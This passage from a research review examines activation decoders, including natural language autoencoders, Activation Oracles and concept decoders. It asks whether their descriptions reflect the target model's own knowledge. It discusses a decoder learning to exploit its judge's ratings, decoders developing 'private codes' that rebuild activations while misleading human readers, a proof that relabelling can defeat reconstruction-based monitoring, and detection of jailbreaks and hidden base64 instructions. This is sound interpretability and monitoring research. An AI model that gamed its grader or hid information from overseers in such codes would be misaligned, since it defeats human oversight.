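| Llama-3.1-8B, reading itself | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 (round 4) | 0.6% → 28.4% |
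| Llama-3.1-8B, read by Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 (round 4) | 1.5% → 36.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, reading itself | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 (round 4) | 0.3% → 55.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, read by Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.638 (round 5) | 0.5% → 30.3% |

The best earlier method scored 0.492 on Llama (UAV) and 0.516 on Mistral (LatentQA). Before preference training, AVPO was behind both.

Comparing good and bad versions seems essential. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on the preferred texts alone raised the gist score only from 0.254 to 0.257. One round of DPO with the same reward brought it to 0.334.

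Repetition probably grows because the reward hardly discourages it. The judge receives only the answers, not the recovered text, and a question-answering model can still find a fact in a repetitive text. AVPO bars repetitive versions from becoming the preferred text, but this filter was evidently too weak. Llama's detail score on Wikipedia texts fell after one round, and the 13% of outputs that had become repetitive accounted for about 70% of the fall.

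Qwen3-32B supplied the gist and detail rewards in training and also graded the final test, which is a more serious problem for the headline scores. The decoder may have learned to write text that leads this particular model to give answers it also rates highly. The competing methods had no such training. On a sample of 2,000 answers, Qwen3-32B's ratings had rank correlations of about 0.88 with those of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, which shows that it is a reasonable judge in general. But a decoder trained on a judge's ratings can still learn to exploit cases where the judge rates answers too highly.

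The anchor score, which uses no judge and measures how well the decoders recover exact names and numbers, did not show this improvement. In the smaller experiment it was 0.232 before DPO and 0.228 after, even though it was part of the reward. Over several rounds it declined gradually for Qwen3-4B and stayed about level for Llama.

Tests on unfamiliar kinds of text give a more independent check, because GPT-4.1-mini graded the open-ended answers and fixed rules graded the rest. With Llama reading its own activations, four rounds of DPO raised the score for identifying the intent of harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the best competing method. In one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, the score for the main complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51, but accuracy fell from 49% to 27% on the patient's age and from 96% to 70% on sex. The question-answering model also scored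 70% on sex when given no text at all. Training therefore probably did improve how well the decoder conveys general meaning, but it also made the decoder worse at recovering some facts.

AVPO invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for the methods that answer questions directly. It gave the right name in only 3% of cases, so it invented fewer names because it usually left them out. The other decoders are asked for the name directly, which pushes them to supply one, but AVPO's decoder never receives the question.

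AVPO is designed for text inversion, and it rewards the decoder for how well it recovers the text the target model read. The decoder would get no reward for reporting a conclusion that the target reached but didn't write down, so the method adds little for someone who already has the input text.

### When the judge has no answer key

Bauer and colleagues had much less success training on preferences. They applied DPO to a trained Activation Oracle to make it follow instructions better, hallucinate less and answer less vaguely, but training was hard to stabilise and often ended in mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same output whatever its input.

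They then tried GRPO-style reinforcement learning, with a language model grading answers against a rubric. A good answer had to be specific, useful, responsive to the instructions and not obviously wrong. It also had to pass a swap test, meaning it should change when the activations come from a meaningfully different context. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others, and they aren't confident the resulting oracle is more useful.

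They blame the judge, which often failed to distinguish good answers from bad ones even with an explicit rubric. The contrast with AVPO supports this, because AVPO's judge has the source text and a question with a definite answer in it. An oracle's judge may have to decide whether a model is about to abandon a line of argument because it doubts an earlier step, and no text contains the answer. If the judge's rankings are mostly noise, DPO can learn nothing consistent from them except which superficial features the judge ranks higher. The two projects also differ in their data and decoders, so the judge may not be the whole explanation.

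### Predicting behaviour through a list of concepts

A model's behaviour offers a standard that needs no judge, because researchers can run the model and record what it does. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that trains on this standard and restricts what the decoder can receive. An encoder compresses the target's activations into a sparse list of concepts, in which only a few entries from a learned dictionary are active. The decoder gets the list and a question about the model, and has to answer from these:

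activations → encoder → active concepts → decoder (with a question) → answer

The encoder and decoder train together. The encoder learns to list whichever concepts help the decoder predict the target's behaviour, and nobody chooses these concepts in advance. The system trains first on a large amount of unlabelled data and then on questions and answers.

A sparse autoencoder instead selects its features by how well they rebuild the activation. Some information takes up little of an activation but has a large effect on what the model does. Reconstruction gives this information little weight, as the declining abilities of NLAs suggest, while behaviour prediction gives it a lot.

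The list also makes the answers easier to check than those of an Activation Oracle. If an answer mentions a hidden hint but no active concept relates to hints, the decoder must have supplied the idea from its own knowledge. This check only works if people can tell what the concepts mean. The concepts' interpretability score, which measures how well a written explanation of a concept matches the cases in which it is active, improved with more training data, as did performance on practical tasks. The system could detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), secret hints and concepts that researchers had implanted in the activations, and identify user attributes that the model had inferred.

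The listed concepts can predict the target's behaviour well even if the target doesn't use them. Suppose the target refuses requests that mention explosives, and most of these requests come from users who write informally. A concept for informal writing would help to predict refusals even if it had no influence on them. Researchers could test for an influence by removing the concept's direction from the target's activations and running the model again. If the refusals continue, the concept was only correlated with them.

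## Whose knowledge the decoder's answer expresses

Suppose a target model processes the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz". A researcher gives the model's activations to a decoder and asks which country the speaker comes from, and the decoder answers "Pakistan". The country might come from the input text, since the name is a strong hint. The target model might have added the country, if it learned about this man in training. Or the decoder might have recovered the name from the activations and supplied a country from its own knowledge.

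The answer reveals something new about the target only if the target added it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues argue that the usual tests can't separate these sources. Their argument has four premises:

1. On the usual tests, a model that reads only the input text scores as well as a decoder that reads activations.
2. Activations preserve enough of the text for a decoder to recover it and answer from that.
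3. When only the target knows the answer, the decoder fails.
4. When only the decoder knows the answer, it gives that answer anyway.

Some researchers conclude that decoders often express their own knowledge, and that a correct answer on an ordinary test is not evidence that the decoder has read the target model's knowledge.

### Questions that the text alone can answer

Researchers usually test decoders by asking for a fact related to something in the input, such as the currency of a country or the company behind a product. Li and colleagues trained a LatentQA decoder, which receives an activation for every token. For comparison, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, without activations. An answer counted as correct if the expected word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

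They also tested text inversion directly by training a separate copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its layer-15 activations. The copy recovered the test inputs almost word for word, and an ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the recovered text. The table gives the accuracy of each method with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Question about | Decoder with activations | Llama with the text | Llama with recovered text |
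|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With Ministral-8B, the text-only model did better than the decoder, at 0.68 against 0.61. With Llama, the decoder had a statistically significant lead on both questions about athletes, so the two did not match on every question. The 20-token limit may partly explain that lead, because ordinary chat models tend to give longer answers. But when the researchers trained a text reader on the LatentQA questions, it averaged only 0.54 on the recovered text, so the result depends on how the text reader is prepared.

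Text recovered from a single activation is much less accurate. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was recovered as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on such text were right about 30% of the time. The untrained Patchscopes method averaged 38%, but it made 32 attempts per activation and was scored as correct if any of them was right. With a single attempt on the same layer, it averaged about 10%.

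These results show that a decoder could pass the tests without reading anything the target added, but not that it does. The target and the decoder are copies of the same model and contain the same facts about currencies, so accuracy can't show which one retrieved the answer.

### People only the target knows

To separate the target model's knowledge from the decoder's, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of 72 made-up people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers fine-tuned the target on 500 biographies and interviews about each person. At test time the target processed only "My name is" and the name, and the decoder had to supply the attributes.

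PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the attributes at random, and he now comes from France and likes skiing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, even the attributes are invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball. The table shows how often the LatentQA decoder named the country that counted as correct.

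| What the target learned | Country counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz is from Pakistan | Pakistan | 0.72 |
| Aziz is from France | France | 0.03 |
| Aziz is from France | Pakistan | 0.94 |
| Brixuna is from Veloria | Veloria | 0.00 |

The Fantasy score was zero for the other five attributes too. The target had learned the material, because when the researchers prompted it directly, it gave the right country 86% of the time and the other attributes 50% to 92% of the time.

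Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled facts, with 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games, but guessing could explain much of this. An ordinary Llama given no activations scored 0.19 on both when allowed the same 32 attempts. There are few popular sports and board games, so 32 guesses sometimes include the right one.

The researchers take the 0.94 as a sign that the decoder relied on its own knowledge. But teaching the target that Aziz is from France may not erase the link between his name and Pakistan that it learned in pre-training. The activation may still encode Pakistan, and the decoder may have read it there. The result shows that the decoder missed France, but not where it got "Pakistan".

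### A decoder that knows more than its target

Li and colleagues got clearer evidence by reversing the experiment. They taught the decoder about the Fantasy people and had it read activations from an ordinary Llama that had never encountered them. A decoder that reported only the target model's knowledge would have scored zero. The LatentQA decoder averaged 0.27 over the six attributes, and Patchscopes averaged 0.37. The activations evidently carried enough of each name for the decoder to supply the attributes from what it had been taught.

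In a related experiment, the Fantasy world now had 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. The target learned about all 200 people, while the decoder learned about 160 and was tested on the other 40. The decoder averaged 0.24, almost the same as a linear probe on the target's activations (0.25).

The researchers suggest that a decoder may have to share its target's knowledge before it can read it. This decoder had learned nothing about the 40 people in the test, so it could not recall their attributes, but it had learned the vocabulary. A decoder that knows ten countries, including Veloria, can guess correctly 10% of the time, or more often if some countries are more common than others. The score of 0.24 may combine guesses with some real reading, but the reversed experiment shows that scores of this size are possible without any information from the target.

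The decoder can also take its answer from the wording of the question. In one example, the input was about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, but the question was worded as if the currency had to be the shekel. The decoder answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

### What a score of zero leaves open

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested question answering and used only models of about 8 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently. They also recovered text from only two layers. They say that decoders can still provide insights, and that they object to the lack of controlled tests.

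The score of zero on PersonaQA-Fantasy has at least two explanations besides the decoder ignoring the target's knowledge. One is that the activations may barely encode the country. A model stores facts in its weights and retrieves them when they are useful, and it does not need the country to process "My name is Gravos Brixuna". The probe's 25% accuracy, on attributes with up to ten values, suggests that only part of this knowledge reaches the activation, at least in a form a simple classifier can use.

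Alternatively, the decoder may be unable to write the answer. It has never encountered "Veloria" and would have to spell an unknown word from a vector, which is much harder than choosing among familiar countries.

An experiment in the paper's appendix supports the explanation about retrieval. The target processed a list of a person's shuffled attributes followed by "Their name is", and the decoder had to give the name. This decoder had been trained on the original version of PersonaQA, so it had learned the names but not the shuffled attributes. When reading the target's last layers, it gave part of the right name up to 14% of the time. When the target had also been trained only on the original version, the decoder did so 0% of the time.

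Only the target changed between these two tests, so the information must have come from the target. The researchers attribute the result to the prompt and to the parameters the two models share. The prompt probably matters because it ends where the target is about to write the name, so the target's last layers must encode it. The success is modest, since the decoder never produced a full name, but it shows that a decoder can pick up knowledge it lacks when the target is using that knowledge.

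### Facts that Activation Oracles recovered

The main response to the zero result comes from Activation Oracles. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 people, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle open-ended questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" On the open models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%.

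These figures are not directly comparable with the zero, which comes from PersonaQA-Fantasy. Karvonen and colleagues used their own version of PersonaQA-Shuffled, in which the answers are real countries and foods. On the shuffled facts, the LatentQA decoder in the earlier study averaged 3.5% over the six attributes, so the gap to explain is between 3.5% and 14%.

Training data probably accounts for much of it, since the broader training mixture greatly improved the Qwen3-8B oracle on this test. That doesn't explain the result for Claude Haiku 3.5, where every training mixture did about equally well. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have stored the facts differently, or that the difference comes from how they trained its oracle.

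The test format may also have contributed. The oracles answered full questions like those in their training data, and the scoring accepted equivalents such as "USA" for "United States". Li and colleagues used phrases to complete, such as "The country of origin for" followed by the name, and averaged their results over layers 1 to 15. They found that rewording a phrase could cut accuracy by as much as 60% on one type of question. Nobody has run both decoders on the same target with the same questions, so we don't know how much each factor contributed.

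Question format also affects the target models' accuracy. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. On yes/no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the models they were reading. A model can evidently encode a fact that it fails to use in its own answer, and a decoder would be most valuable in that case.

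The shuffled test is fairly good evidence that the oracles read the target's knowledge, because the name doesn't predict the shuffled country and the oracle never trained on the biographies. However, the 5% baseline comes from an untrained decoder, and training may change how well an oracle guesses, for instance by making its answers shorter. The missing check is to run the same oracle on the original model with the same names and questions, which would give its true guessing rate.

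In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues removed most of what the original model already encodes. They fine-tuned models on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chats. Both the original and the fine-tuned model then processed a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle received the difference between their activations:

h(difference) = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

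Anything that both models encode the same way cancels out, including most of the request's text. An auditing agent could usually identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky finance, from the oracle's descriptions. The agent's score averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as with the best earlier method that reads activations. Higher scores required noticing that the model was unsafe, but most of these models rarely showed unsafe behavior. In some runs the agent could also question the models, so the results don't come from the oracle's descriptions alone.

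The oracles' success with hidden instructions is weaker evidence that their answers express the target's knowledge. The target, a fine-tuned Llama, received a secret instruction in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Because the prompt contains the encoded instruction and base64 is reversible, a capable reader of the text might decode it without learning anything from the target.

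### Descriptions that were more useful than the text

Bazzani and Mossing looked for cases where a text-only reader does worse than a reader of the decoder's output. They used their tests of dating prose and guessing a blogger's age group, and another test of identifying the native language of people writing in English. Knowing these attributes helps a model predict the next word, but chat training probably doesn't teach it to state them. The researchers removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

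Qwen3-8B made each guess under 32 wordings of the question, given either the document or descriptions that an NLA had written from Qwen3-8B's own activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions under almost every wording, so one badly phrased question is unlikely to have caused the result. The LatentQA decoder showed no overall advantage on the same comparison.

The Mohammad Aziz example is like a model that can't identify where an essay's author comes from when asked, although its activations reflect patterns typical of Urdu speakers. The evidence is in the text, but recognising it takes skill, which could belong to either the target or the decoder.

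The decoder may have acquired some of the knowledge in its answer from another model. In its warm start, the NLA learned to imitate notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written on 100,000 documents. Sonnet may be better than Qwen at noticing an author's style, and the decoder could have learned to recover phrases from the activation and comment on them as Sonnet would.

The descriptions also give Qwen much more material, with 32 to 64 descriptions for each document, eight at each of four to eight positions. A person who reads dozens of notes on a text may date it better than someone who answers at once, even if the notes contain only what a careful reader could find. A fairer test would train a copy of Qwen3-8B to write Sonnet's notes from the text, then give an ordinary Qwen the same number of those notes. If the NLA descriptions still helped more, that would be much stronger evidence that the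 information came from the target.

The benefit also depends on who uses the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, and Bazzani and Mossing note that this leaves less for the descriptions to add. The descriptions may help someone studying Qwen by revealing what it recognises, but someone who only wants to know a book's period could ask a stronger model.

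### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether decoders help a strong reader who already has the text. An automated system looked for odd behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real user requests, then edited the prompts and generated new responses to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had misled the model, and when they were changed to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

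These experiments provide questions with known answers. A predictor reads the original transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors can also call a tool that reads the target's activations, up to five times. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With Activation Oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
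|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two clearly made Gemini's worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target either. More tool calls, more token positions and a night of automated prompt tuning made no difference.

The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. The predictor received a description that named the feature as the cause for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Looser clues appeared for 47% of the edits that worked and 30% of those that didn't. Adding these clues to the transcript-based prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001, so most of this information was already in the transcript.

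The tools did change individual predictions. In one case, Gemma mistook code produced by a decompiler (a program that reconstructs source code from a compiled program) for a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Opus initially thought the surrounding decompiler output had prompted this mistake. The NLA descriptions repeated the phrase about optimisation and never mentioned decompilers, so Opus correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without that output.

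The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that worked.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools did well on models with implanted secrets because a secret word appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out in a description. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, and the predictor needs to know how the target uses it. Similarly, "France" would stand out in a description of Mohammad Aziz, but the reader would learn nothing new from a remark about his name.

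The result could mean that activations lack information about causes or that current decoders fail to extract it. The researchers didn't let predictors change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. Nobody knows how accurate a prediction can be without running it. The researchers regard the test as a stand-in for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's answer.

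They raise a related doubt about hypotheses that come from decoders. In each of four published NLA case studies, including one on a model that ignored a faulty calculator, Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. A decoder might still help to choose between plausible guesses, but producing the right one doesn't show that the decoder was needed.

### Controls that separate the sources

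The most direct control gives each source a different answer. Li and colleagues propose something similar, a dataset on which the target and the decoder respond differently to the same input. For Mohammad Aziz, researchers could teach the target that he comes from France and the decoder that he comes from Brazil, then use an input in which he introduces himself during a trip to Japan. The decoder's answer would then point to its source:

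| Decoder's answer | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Japan | The input text |
| France | What the target learned |
| Brazil | What the decoder learned |
| Pakistan | The association with his name, which both models share |

All four countries are real, so the decoder can write any of them. Rotating the countries across many people would prevent a general bias toward one country from affecting the result. The researchers should also run the decoder on an untaught copy of the target with the same inputs. If the decoder writes "France" equally often for the taught and untaught copies, its answer does not come from what the target was taught.

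For questions about real models, where nobody controls what each one knows, the most useful comparison is again with a text reader given the same training and the same number of attempts. An unprepared chat model can be a very weak baseline. On the original PersonaQA, Ministral scored 0.03 on countries from the text alone, usually because it refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit, while its LatentQA decoder scored 1.00. The decoder scored only 0.01 on the shuffled countries, so it had been inferring the original countries from names rather than reading the target's knowledge.

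If a decoder's output never mentions France, the decoder may have missed the information, or the target model may not have retrieved it yet. To tell which, researchers can train a probe on the same activations and also read the target at a point where it needs the country, such as the end of "Mohammad Aziz was born in". If the probe finds France and the decoder doesn't, the decoder is missing information that is in the activations. If neither finds France after "My name is Mohammad Aziz" but both find it after "Mohammad Aziz was born in", the target hadn't yet retrieved the fact in the first case.

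## What a high reconstruction score shows about the text

Unlike question-answering decoders, an NLA has a built-in check, a reconstructor that tries to rebuild the activation from the text. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn, the training objective doesn't require the text to be true of the activation, even when the reconstruction succeeds. The reconstruction score is the main figure that researchers publish for an NLA, so a user can easily mistake it for a measure of the text's accuracy.

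### Sufficient, grounded and true

A text is sufficient if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. A claim in the text is grounded if altering it makes the reconstruction measurably worse. A claim is true if it matches the facts. Researchers usually check this against the text the target model read, because nobody can look up what an activation encodes.

A description can score high for reconstruction even when most of its details are false, as an example from Dingeto shows. The activation came from a small model trained on stories built from a template. In the story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The activation came from a point after the compass but before the juggling. The decoder's description scored 0.94 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although four of its five details were false.

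| Detail in the description | Detail in the story | Fall in score when altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, not grounded |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 | False, grounded |
| Paints | Juggles | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 | False, not grounded |

The description as a whole was sufficient, but the reconstruction depended on three false details and hardly at all on the true one. A text can also be true but insufficient. For example, "This is a story" is true of every text in that dataset, so it would give the reconstructor almost no useful information.

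A decoder's output can also be true of the source text without being faithful to the activation. Another decoder in the same experiments correctly wrote that Mia goes on to juggle. The activation could not have contained this, because the story had not yet reached that point. The decoder had guessed correctly from eight possible activities.

### Altering one claim at a time

Dingeto used the same test on a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, with ordinary web text. A language model picked out the specific claims in each description and rewrote the description with one claim changed and everything else left alone. The reconstructor then processed both versions. The score is

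r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and the floor is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and unrelated ones. The grounding of a claim c is the fall in this score:

drop(c) = r(original text) − r(text with c altered)

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, for which Dingeto tried 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Suppose the floor is 0.4 and altering a claim lowers the cosine from 0.904 to 0.901. The score falls from 0.504/0.6 = 0.84 to 0.501/0.6 = 0.835. The drop of 0.005 is a quarter of the lowest threshold, so the claim is not grounded. (The floor of 0.4 is only for illustration. The measured floor was about zero, which makes the score nearly equal to the cosine.)

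The descriptions had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, but only 4.2% of the 1,517 claims were grounded at the lowest threshold, 2.1% at the middle one and 1.6% at the highest. Random variation probably didn't hide many larger effects, because 95% of the score changes from edits with no grounding signal were below 0.017.

The measured rate of grounding depends heavily on the quality of the edits. When a different language model made the edits, only 68% of them changed exactly one claim. The rest usually rewrote nearby material too, which made grounding look about seven times as common. The editor used for the final figures made valid edits 99% of the time.

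Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control test where the activation was known to encode a topic, the score detected that topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded details at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, but the two tests differ so much that this is only a rough guess. Repetition could also hide grounding. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", they had to replace "rabbit" many times in a single description. Changing only one mention would have left the reconstructor plenty of evidence for "rabbit".

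The general subject of a description seems to account for most of its score. Dingeto altered whole descriptions and measured how much of the score remained:

| Change to the description | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
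| Hide content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Reconstruction depends on the content words as a group, but usually not on any particular fact. Most of the specific facts may not be in the activation, at least in a form a linear probe can find. After correction for chance, probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18% of the time. A decoder that has to write several specific-sounding sentences from such an activation will probably invent many of the details.

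Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the decoder for grounded claims. Both raised the reward, but the share of grounded claims at the middle threshold barely changed, from 2.1% to 2.5% with one and 2.0% with the other. The decoder had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

### Private codes

The false details in Mia's story have a different cause. The decoder and the reconstructor train together, so the decoder can develop wording that helps the reconstructor but misleads readers. If the decoder writes "mirror" whenever the activation encodes a compass, the reconstructor can learn to treat "mirror" as a compass. Dingeto calls such wording a private code.

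A decoder can encode information in details that the activation doesn't contain. In this experiment, the decoder always named an activity, although the activation came from a point before the story mentioned one. A choice among eight activities can carry up to three bits of information about something else, and training rewards the decoder for using those bits.

Codes appeared in all five standard training runs, across two kinds of synthetic text. For the affected details, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. To check that the codes were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on the decoder's output. Grounding for the coded details fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. A generally worse reconstructor should have lowered grounding for the true claims too.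 A reconstructor trained on differently worded descriptions gave nearly the same result.

Codes probably develop more easily in these experiments than they would in a large NLA. The target models had only eight layers. The descriptions also followed a template with a place for every detail, whether or not the activation contained it, while a decoder that writes freely can leave a detail out.

### Do larger NLAs use codes?

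*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that a reconstruction score by itself can never rule codes out. Let σ be any reversible relabelling of texts, such as swapping "reward" and "penalty" wherever they occur. Suppose the decoder applies σ to each description y, and the reconstructor R undoes it before rebuilding the activation. The result is

R(σ⁻¹(σ(y))) = R(y)

The rebuilt activation is identical, so every score based on it is too, but a person reading the new descriptions would believe the opposite of the truth about rewards. The proof shows only that such a pair is possible. In practice, wholesale relabelling is unlikely because the model is first trained on ordinary summaries and then penalized for moving away from that starting point.

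The same paper tested for codes in the released Qwen NLA by having an outside language model reword descriptions of 60 conversations without changing their meaning. It measured damage as the angle by which the rebuilt activation moved, divided by the angle between the original rebuilt activation and one rebuilt from another conversation's description. Rewording caused median damage of 0.021, so the reconstructor hardly depends on the decoder's choice of words. Shuffling the words caused damage of 0.152, about seven times as much.

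The paper concludes that any convention the two models share is mostly about word order. But shuffling also destroys ordinary meaning, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so this result could occur without a code. A comparison that held the amount of rewording constant gave better evidence of a small code. In it, substitutions by the outside model did slightly more damage than substitutions from the decoder's own list of likely words. A few rewordings also did much more damage than the median. The damage was above 0.25 for 5% of them, and a person reading them could not have told which. The outside model came from the same family as the decoder, so a less closely related model might have done more damage.

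Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting the text to be more coherent, or cutting it to two or three sentences, lowered FVE substantially, but these changes also remove information, so the larger drops are little evidence for or against codes.

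Results may differ from one NLA to another. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* swapped the reconstructors of a Qwen NLA and a Gemma NLA, then used them to compare descriptions with true and false accounts of a conversation. Qwen's reconstructor did no better than Gemma's on Qwen's descriptions. Gemma's reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's on Gemma's descriptions, but 18 points worse when the true accounts were paraphrased. The paper could not explain this reversal.

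Text can be mostly false and still allow good reconstruction, even without a code. The paper cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who began training an NLA on deliberately implausible descriptions. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. A user could hardly tell from the two FVE scores that the share of plausible claims differed tenfold.

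### False details that fit the theme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined false claims in the descriptions from their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that could be checked against the source text and judge whether each was true. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or details, and the false claims still tended to fit the theme. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage never mentions.

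Researchers deleted claims from the text one at a time and measured the effect on the reconstruction. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim that fitted the theme worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Individual results varied widely around these averages, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

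This is compatible with Dingeto's 2%, because deleting a claim and altering it are different tests. Deleting the name of the Korean chronicle removes a clue that the passage is about Korean history, but replacing it with the name of another Korean chronicle keeps that clue, so the score may hardly change. A false detail can therefore improve the reconstruction by conveying the right theme.

The rate of false claims stayed flat during training, which is surprising because true claims help more than false ones. Later descriptions may have been more informative, and since more specific claims are easier to get wrong, this could have cancelled out an improvement in accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude from the flat rate that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage false claims directly.

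Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable, which is useful to an auditor. But recurrence is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same decoder describes them all, so it can repeat the same mistake.

All of these checks concern the input text. They can't show how often an NLA is wrong about what the target model is planning or why it gave an answer, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

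### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction cannot verify claims of this kind. The paper calls an explanation faithful when it gives an internal state the role that state actually plays in producing the output. But to reconstruct an activation, a text only has to identify the state.

For example, a description might say that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the state. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not lower the score either, provided the reconstructor mapped the new wording to much the same region of activation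 space.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the model's internal state. In earlier work, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the original answer, replacing it would have made no difference.

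Following Gottlob Frege, Šekrst and Geld point out that "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" refer to the same place in different ways. Only the first phrase helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, but both would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from them. Šekrst and Geld also use Robert Nozick's idea that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Someone who believes the claim about softening bad news because of its score does not meet this condition, since a false claim could have scored just as well.

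Editing NLA descriptions can change what a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that showed a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the reward, so they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and rebuilt one activation from the original text and another from the edited text. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activation at a single token made the model give odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect.

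Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice. But they point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and that all of these could respond to the edit in the same way. They also note that the experiment on the model, not the reconstruction score, established the effect.

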